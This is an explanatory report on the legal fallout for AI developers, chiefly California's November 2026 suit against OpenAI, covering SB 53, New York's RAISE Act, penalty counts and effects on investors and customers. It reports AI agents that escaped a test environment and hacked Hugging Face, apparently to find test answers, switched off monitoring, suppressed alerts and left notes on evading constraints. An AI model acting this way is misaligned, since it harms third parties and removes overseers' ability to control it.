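# Collateral consequences of public enforcement against AI developers: investor suits, other regulators and customers

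## What are the collateral consequences of a public enforcement case?

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The suit grew out of a July 2026 attack in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) left an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks civil penalties and court orders to change how OpenAI operates. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

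A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. The suit is an example of public enforcement, meaning legal action by a government body, from a demand for documents to a lawsuit or a fine. Its target is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. (California and New York law define the group by how much computing power goes into training.)

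A formal penalty is one that the enforcing body or the court imposes, such as a fine, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) or the surrender of profits. A collateral consequence is a burden that someone else imposes because of the case. If a San Francisco judge orders OpenAI to pay California, the payment is a formal penalty. If a bank reads the complaint and moves its contract to another AI supplier, the lost revenue is a collateral consequence. OpenAI's legal bills and the hours its engineers spend answering the state's questions are also burdens, but they fit neither term.

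### What outsiders can see at each stage

A state case typically runs from a preservation letter to a subpoena, then a complaint, and ends in a settlement or judgment. States skip steps, and several states may be at different stages of cases against the same company. Investors, customers and other regulators can react only to what they can see, and that varies a good deal by stage.

In a preservation letter, officials ask a company to keep records they may want later. OpenAI received one on 4 August 2026 from fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, who wanted it to keep everything relating to the Hugging Face incident. According to the Iowa Attorney General's (2026) summary, they also asked the company to protect employees who report wrongdoing and to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that it had such tests under control. The State attorneys general (2026)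 wrote that their concerns rested on "facts already in the public record". Outsiders could therefore learn from the letter that fifteen states were considering their options, but nothing new about what had happened inside OpenAI.

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, and whether the public hears of one depends largely on the officials who send it. Alabama, one of the fifteen states, announced its subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August in a press release that described it as a follow-up to the joint letter (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The state also published the subpoena's full text online (Alabama Attorney General's subpoena, 2026). In June, a coalition of attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about ChatGPT's effects on its users, including its handling of health data and its treatment of minors. The public learned of that earlier subpoena from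 a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the report.

A company's answers to a state subpoena are much harder for outsiders to see than the state's questions. Under California's *Government Code section 11183*, an officer who divulges confidential business material from a subpoena commits a misdemeanor and is disqualified from state office, with a few exceptions. One exception, in *Government Code section 11181*, lets officials share evidence of unlawful activity with prosecutors in California, other states or the federal government who are responsible for investigating it. The recipients must agree to keep the material confidential, a condition the California Attorney General quotes in a legal opinion on these rules. Another exception lets officials present the evidence to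 a court. Other American prosecutors can therefore receive evidence from California without the public knowing, while shareholders and customers have to wait for a court filing.

That filing is the complaint, which opens the state's lawsuit. At least one fact in California's complaint came out of the investigation: OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also describes agents gaining administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and intrusions into foreign government databases that held health information.

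California's complaint is one side's account, and it makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that the state has yet to prove. The investigation had also yielded little by the time the state sued. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this part of the suit as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Either way, the complaint gives a figure of 80 incidents but doesn't describe most of them.

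Much more may come out if the case continues. Before trial, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, and some of that material becomes public, though judges can seal trade secrets. In a judgment, the court states what the company did and which laws it broke. Outsiders usually learn less from a settlement. The state announces the sum and the company's promises, but companies commonly settle without admitting wrongdoing, so the public may never get an authoritative account of the facts. California's suit was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, so any reactions to it by then were based on accusations.

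### How a case turns into other costs

A collateral consequence can reach the company through its investors, through other regulators or through its customers.

Investors who lose money when news of the case lowers the share price may sue the company for misleading them. They may also sue its directors, on the company's behalf, for failing to prevent the trouble.

Another regulator may read the complaint or receive evidence from the state, then open a case under its own law, with its own penalties. The regulators of most interest here are abroad, especially in the European Union, but a second American state also counts.

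Customers may delay a purchase, demand better contract terms or leave, because they fear a service interruption or don't want to explain to their own clients why they rely on a company that a state calls dangerous. This risk is significant for OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that most of its current revenue comes from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

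These consequences can also cause one another. If large customers leave, revenue falls, and investors then have a loss to sue over even if the state wins no money.

### Telling the case apart from the incident

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, two weeks before the fifteen attorneys general wrote their letter and nearly four months before California sued. An investor, a regulator in Brussels and a bank's head of security could all read about the attack the same day Bonta's staff did. Each of them might have done what they later did even if no state had become involved.

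Collateral consequences are hard to measure mainly because one incident can prompt the state, investors, foreign regulators and customers to act separately. A lawsuit or cancelled contract that follows a state's case is therefore not necessarily a consequence of it. Nobody can observe what would have happened after the same incident without enforcement, but four tests narrow the possibilities.

One test is whether the reaction came after outsiders learned of the case. An earlier reaction cannot be a result of it. Outsiders may learn of a case before it is officially announced, as the leak about the June subpoena shows. Passing this test proves very little, since nearly everything that happens to OpenAI from now on will come after California's suit.

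Another test is whether the later actor cites the earlier case. A shareholder who blames California's suit for a fall in the share price has at least claimed a link. But lawyers like to quote government complaints to strengthen their claims, including claims they would have brought anyway. A missing citation is also inconclusive, because a company that drops a supplier seldom publishes its reasons.

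It is more telling if the later actor uses evidence that the case produced. If a regulator or a shareholder's lawyer builds an argument on the figure of more than 80 losses of control, part of that argument comes from California's investigation. By contrast, in August 2026 the fifteen attorneys general relied on public facts, and Alabama's lawyers defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" in their subpoena partly by pointing to OpenAI's own blog post. Both actions were responses to what OpenAI had disclosed, and would have been possible without any earlier government case. This test can miss a link when prosecutors exchange evidence in confidence.

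The remaining test is whether similar companies that no state sued met the same reaction. OpenAI has in effect raised this point in its own defense, when Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If that is correct, and business customers grow about equally wary of all the labs, the suit explains little of OpenAI's loss. If customers leave OpenAI but stay with rivals that had comparable incidents, the suit becomes a better explanation.

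Comparisons of this kind are always imperfect. States do not choose their targets at random, and the company they sue may simply have had the worst incident. A suit against one developer may also frighten the investors and customers of others, who wonder which company is next. If all the companies suffered equally, the comparison would show no effect even if the effect was large. The effects of any one case against OpenAI are also hard to isolate because the company faces several government cases at once. By the time California sued over the Hugging Face incident, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, such as dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of suicide. A school district that dropped ChatGPT in late November could have been responding to any of these suits.

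OpenAI's delayed stock market listing shows how the tests work in practice. On 11 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would not go public in 2026. California's suit cannot have caused the delay, because it came two months later. The timing does not rule out Alabama's subpoena or the letter that fifteen states had sent OpenAI five weeks before the announcement. Altman's stated reason, however, was "everything happening with safety", and he did not point to anything that the states had uncovered. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, connects that remark to the alarm that followed the resignation of a researcher, Jacob Coxon, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and mentions no state's investigation.

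Anthropic faced the same public alarm as OpenAI, at closer range, and still went public in November, so general worry about AI safety was evidently not enough to keep a developer off the market. Something particular to OpenAI may have mattered more, but the comparison doesn't show whether that was the incident itself, the state of its business or the official inquiries. This evidence doesn't justify counting OpenAI's delay as a collateral consequence, though it doesn't rule out that the states' interest played some part.

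### Which developers have listed shares

When a company's shares trade on an exchange, the public can see the price fall on the day of bad news, and many people who bought at the higher price can say they overpaid. A private company has fewer investors and no daily price. Its investors can still sue, but they have a harder time showing what a particular piece of news cost them.

Four of the five American developers that matter most here had listed shares in early December 2026: Google (through its parent, Alphabet), Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. OpenAI was still private.

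SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went public on 12 June 2026, raising about $75 billion at $135 a share. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reports that SpaceX had bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February, so anyone who buys SpaceX shares is now also exposed to xAI's legal troubles. Many people will be exposed without choosing to be, because funds that track the main stock indexes have to hold the company. The pool of possible plaintiffs is therefore very large, but they may find it hard to show a loss. The AI business brought in $3.2 billion of the group's $18.67 billion in revenue in 2025, and news about rockets or satellite internet can easily outweigh the effect of a state's case against xAI on the share price. Shareholders of Alphabet and Meta, which have been listed for many years, would face a similar difficulty because both companies still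 earn most of their money from advertising.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026, three days after California sued OpenAI. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever. Because Anthropic's business is almost entirely AI, its share price should respond more to legal news about AI than that of SpaceX or Alphabet. The price has been volatile so far. The shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50, reached $114.99 and traded at around $95 that afternoon. They had no market price before California sued, so nobody can use them to measure how investors in a rival reacted to the suit.

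OpenAI has taken only the preliminary step towards a listing. In June it announced that it had sent the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document in which a company tells future shareholders about its business and risks. It had not set a date, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. On 4 November Brockman said he expected the company to be ready in 2027, Kitson reports.

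OpenAI, the developer with the most state cases against it, is thus the one without a public share price. Its investors have put in more than $180 billion, according to Garfinkle, but they cannot yet bring the most familiar kind of investor lawsuit, which follows a sudden drop in the price of a listed share. That will change if OpenAI lists. It will then also have to describe any important pending state cases in a public registration statement, and buyers of its shares will be able to sue over errors or omissions in that statement.

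## What penalties can a state impose on an AI developer?

Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on dishonest and unlawful business practices, and under public nuisance law, which lets officials act against dangers to the whole community. He did not use the law that California had passed a year earlier for companies like OpenAI. That law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law is far smaller, but the state may be able to prove many more violations, and it can also ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

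### California's AI safety law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers have some duties under SB 53, but only large ones face penalties.

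Most of the duties concern openness about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

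A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

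SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, even if the company underestimated a danger.

California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity, for a large developer that breaches any of these duties. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A large developer must have annual revenue of more than $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue.

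Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power involved for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

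SB 53 had a more basic limitation in the Hugging Face incident. The state said the hack did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has high thresholds. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. AI agents can evidently spend days inside another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the earlier one.

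California Attorney General Bonta might still have used other parts of SB 53. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits both kinds of conduct, but he would have had to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk, or that the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. He would also have gained little, because SB 53 lets him sue for penalties but does not expressly let him seek an order changing how a company tests its models.

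### Has anyone paid a penalty under SB 53?

No penalty under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December 2026, though there had been accusations, mainly from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

The first came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model. The question was whether OpenAI should have added extra safeguards because of the model's hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its policy required them only if a model combined such abilities with long-range autonomy, the capacity to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that autonomy but conceded that the wording of its policy was "ambiguous".

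In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. This allegation is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published the document that SB 53 requires, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers in four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), it then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any tiers.

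OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI did assess some of the risks, since it rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in the older policy. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had exposed. If OpenAI promised a rating in that category and never produced one, its other assessments don't obviously make up for it.

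The Midas Project cannot itself sue over the matter. If Bonta sued and proved three violations, he could win at most $3 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). The final law uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, but it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated in New York.

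The amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. As in California, the state attorney general has to sue for these penalties.

Developers will have much less time to report a critical safety incident in New York. They will have 72 hours from when they determine that one has happened or know enough to reasonably believe it has. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulates New York's banks and insurers. The office can write further rules and pass the reports on to the attorney general, who may learn of a problem well before the public does. But New York defines a critical safety incident in nearly the same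 way as California, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall outside the 72-hour rule as well.

The new office can also impose a small penalty by itself. Large developers must file a statement every two years with their addresses and, if they are privately held, the names of everyone who owns 5% or more. After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of these charges comes to only $365,000, but Morrison Foerster notes that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

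Congress could still override both states. Wiley Rein says New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state AI laws with a single federal one.

### Why private claims end up under other laws

The RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue. SB 53 is less explicit, but only the attorney general can seek its penalties, and the only private suits it creates are for whistleblowers. The law firm Steptoe reads SB 53 the same way.

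SB 53's whistleblower provision protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. If a developer punishes one of them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of SB 53 to the authorities or a superior, the employee can sue, ask for a quick court order and recover legal fees. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. New York's law has no equivalent provision.

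Everyone else who suffers a loss has to rely on other law. An investor who overpaid for shares has to show under securities law that the company misled investors. Someone who bought a subscription because of a false safety promise can use consumer law. A business whose data an AI agent exposed can look to the security terms in its contract. SB 53 doesn't block these claims, because its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies.

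SB 53 may help investors who sue a developer, since it requires developers to publish frameworks with detailed promises about safety. If a company departs from its framework, the attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation. Investors who relied on the framework do not face that cap, because their claim depends on what they lost. However, SB 53 does not treat a fall in share value as property damage, so an incident that cut a developer's market value by billions of dollars would not count as catastrophic for that reason.

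Private plaintiffs in California can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. They can get restitution, meaning their money back, and an injunction, but not damages or civil penalties, according to a table of remedies in the California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws (Civil - Private Actions)*. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies cannot control their models and "must be stopped". Bonta sued four days later, so his suit cannot have prompted theirs.

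### The older laws that states use

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, which is broad enough for officials to use against an AI company without a law about AI. Under *Business and Professions Code § 17206*, the penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation. The attorney general, district attorneys and some county and city lawyers, including San Francisco's, can sue for it. A local prosecutor could therefore sue a developer that has already settled with the state's AI regulators.

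California's separate false advertising law has the same $2,500 limit. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, a court must impose a penalty for every violation but weighs the circumstances when setting the amount.

In a public nuisance case, the state doesn't have to prove that the company deceived anyone. Boone reports that Bonta argues OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The usual remedy is abatement, a court order to remove the danger at the defendant's expense.

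The argument is uncertain because nuisance law developed around physical problems such as polluted water and blocked roads, and judges may hesitate to extend it to software tests. OpenAI can also argue that little is left to abate, since it strengthened its safeguards and monitoring after the attack. Bonta answers that the threat continues, pointing to further attacks by OpenAI's agents that came to light after July and to OpenAI's refusal to describe all of the incidents it knows about.

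Other states have their own consumer protection laws, some with higher penalties. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land (2026). In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office also asks the court to abate ChatGPT as a public nuisance. Attorney General James Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*.

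Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over what they call unfounded claims that ChatGPT is safe. The states coordinated and share lawyers but filed separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Each can therefore ask its own court for penalties under its own law, and a win for OpenAI in Kansas would not end the case in Montana.

### How the count changes the total

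At $10,000 per violation, Uthmeier would need at least 100,000 violations to reach even $1 billion in penalties. Whether that is realistic depends on what a court counts as one violation, and penalties in California depend on the same question.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer posted five false statements about safety on its website and left them there for 100 days, during which one million Californians used its product. At California's maximum of $2,500, the possible totals are:

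| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 5 | $12,500 |
| Each day the statements were online | 100 | $250,000 |
| Each user | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The company did the same thing in all three cases, yet the largest total is 200,000 times the smallest. A state will prefer to count each user as a violation, and it has a reasonable argument for doing so if the company deceived its customers. The company will reply that most of them never read the statements. The judge can accept the state's count but choose a much lower amount per violation. At $10 for each of the million users, the company would owe $10 million.

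A court would find it harder to count violations by user for the Hugging Face attack itself, because the agents were not serving customers. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) lists some numbers from the state's complaint that a court might use instead. If each of the 80 losses of control were a violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face would make it $1.75 million, and counting each of their roughly 17,600 separate actions would make it $44 million.

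Even $44 million is small for a company that has raised more than $180 billion. To impose a penalty large enough to matter to OpenAI, California will probably have to base it on the number of people OpenAI misled with its safety promises.

### Orders to change how a company works

California also wants OpenAI to give up money it made from the alleged violations. This could mean restitution to people who lost money, or disgorgement, where the company surrenders its gains whether or not anyone lost the same amount. Disgorgement could in principle far exceed the civil penalties, but the gains are hard to calculate. Nobody paid OpenAI for the experimental agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the state would have to argue that careless testing saved the company money or let it release better models sooner, and then estimate how much that was worth.

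An injunction doesn't have this problem, because the state only has to specify what OpenAI must do differently. The penalty for disobeying one is fairly small. Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 17207*, a company that intentionally violates an injunction against unfair competition owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Violating a single term for a year could therefore cost up to about $2.2 million. But judges can also punish disobedience as contempt of court, and a large company is unlikely to defy a court openly for a year, so the expense of an injunction comes mostly from obeying it.

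OpenAI has given some idea of how high that expense could be. In August 2026, it called on California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing. It said that its own stricter security had taken "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute", and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, adds that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger controls in place.

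These statements include no figures, and OpenAI had a reason to stress the expense. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors who cannot afford them. But even a short delay could cost more than the statutory penalties. If a court order held up a new model for a month, and this cost the smallest company covered by SB 53 a tenth of its revenue for that month, the loss would be about $4 million, four times the maximum penalty for a violation. An injunction against OpenAI would also bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could carry on as before, whereas the law it asked for would have slowed them too.

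The cost to OpenAI depends heavily on what the judge orders. If OpenAI only had to keep the safeguards it adopted over the summer, the order would add little, because the company was already paying for them as a result of the incident months before California sued. An order to suspend some kinds of testing until an outside expert approved them could add more, since the state's case would be responsible for any delay beyond what OpenAI had accepted voluntarily.

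## How did one incident lead several states to act against OpenAI?

When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, one state was already suing the company and several others were investigating it. Those cases were about ChatGPT and its users. The attack gave more states a reason to act and gave the states already suing or investigating OpenAI something to add to their cases.

### Cases that began before the attack

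On 29 April, the Iowa attorney general's office asked the state's Executive Council, a group of senior officials, for permission to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI and perhaps sue it over ChatGPT and other products. In the request, *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), the office explained that no court had yet decided claims like these and that the work would be long and expensive. It wanted to pay the firm a contingent fee, normally a share of whatever the state wins.

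Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state alleges negligence, unfair trade practices and breaches of product liability law. Among other changes, Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

On 12 June a coalition of states served OpenAI with the subpoena about ChatGPT that the Wall Street Journal then revealed. Besides health data and minors, the states asked about advertising, older users and how OpenAI keeps people coming back, according to the passage Goddard quotes. They also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". The next day the Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general about the investigation, but none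 had replied when it published its story, ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). It is therefore unclear how many members of this coalition later took up the Hugging Face attack.

### The attack and the first responses

In July OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and was running them in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, apparently to find the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the models accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or the availability of its products.

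OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This may be the most useful fact for state lawyers, because the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI did say this, it will have trouble defending the assurance after failing to notice hundreds of its agents attacking another business.

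The fifteen attorneys general sent their preservation letter on 3 August, and news of it spread the next day. *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026) reports that all fifteen were Republicans and that none had yet sued over the attack. The attorneys general took their facts from Reuters, the BBC and other news outlets, and from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. They also quoted press reports of earlier warning signs. An agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and OpenAI had found monitoring systems disconnected in earlier tests.

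The letter asked OpenAI to keep eleven kinds of records, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards during testing. If an employee warned that nobody was watching the agents, the states want that message preserved for when they reach court. The attorneys general reminded OpenAI that a court could punish it for losing such evidence. They also asked OpenAI to stop this kind of testing, but that request had less force because only a court could have made it binding.

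Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the group. She accused OpenAI of downplaying the breach and being vague about it in public (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

Alabama followed its earlier request to OpenAI with a subpoena, which it announced on 24 August. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, names the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as the main law that OpenAI may have broken. Attorney General Steve Marshall called the attack an "AI lab leak" and said that states had to protect consumers without giving up innovation or America's lead over other countries.

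Two days later OpenAI published a report on the attack, acknowledging that the agents had also compromised part of its own research infrastructure. It said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model until stronger controls were ready, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The pause resembles what the fifteen states had asked for, but OpenAI had reason to pause even without the letter from Iowa, because its agents had just broken into another company without its knowledge and more capable models could do worse.

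California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation of the attack by September at the latest. He served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua. By then he was looking beyond Hugging Face. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into "incidents" resulting from OpenAI's operations and models, and says the office was also monitoring the rest of the industry.

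By the end of September, a nonprofit AI safety group had also sued OpenAI over the attack (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

### The October lawsuits

On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona and West Virginia had signed the August letter.

These suits are mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, but they also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. They raise a newer concern too, that AI agents may commit computer crimes or deceive people against their users' wishes. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states support this concern by citing OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa went further and made OpenAI's testing of agents a separate claim, a month before California sued over the same subject.

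Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's landmark August settlement with states over teenagers' use of social media also influenced the timing. Much of the case against OpenAI follows the same pattern, with claims about addictive design, misleading safety promises and children's data. Attorneys general had just seen from the Meta settlement that cases like this can succeed.

### The November lawsuits

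Four nonprofits sued five companies on 12 November. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes their aim as halting further development. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until early 2026.

The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs begins with the July attack and then lists incidents involving other targets. AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database. One sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. According to the news stories the nonprofits cite, Anthropic's models were responsible for the last two incidents. The groups thus argue that the whole industry has lost control of its products, and they want a court order rather than money.

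Bonta's suit, filed four days later, is narrower. Its only defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business the foundation controls. The case is called *People v. OpenAI Foundation* because California's attorney general sues on behalf of the state's people.

Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI told the public. California Attorney General Bonta says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and repeatedly promised suitable safeguards, including robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to contain its models. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing even when it had evidence that the safeguards were insufficient. He also says that in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

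Deception is a convenient claim because the state can bring it without proving harm to OpenAI's customers. The victims of the July attack were Hugging Face and some of its users, and probably few of them relied on OpenAI's promises. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a public prosecutor only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public. OpenAI's best defense may be that its promises were general descriptions of its approach, which no reasonable person would read as a guarantee that nothing could escape.

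Bonta also alleges that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, the company told his office about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The public had therefore not heard about at least 54 of them. These may not all have been serious, since losing control of an agent could arguably mean anything from it opening a web page it was told to avoid to it breaking into a hospital's records. The gap is less damning if OpenAI withheld only trivial cases, but it becomes some of the state's strongest evidence if the company withheld anything resembling the July attack.

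Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, and Bonta says he can't either. He says OpenAI refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about, and he argues that the true extent of its violations is therefore unknown. A lawsuit gives him a stronger way to find out, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce the records and punish the company if it doesn't.

Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This gives developers an incentive not to look for failures, because anyone who wants to sue them can use what they find and publish.

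Bonta asks for civil penalties against each of the two entities separately, in addition to the court orders and repayments he seeks.

### Is OpenAI being singled out?

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and this claim has some support. Anthropic's models have apparently also caused incidents. According to Johnson, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If weak monitoring is common, the July attack could have happened at another company.

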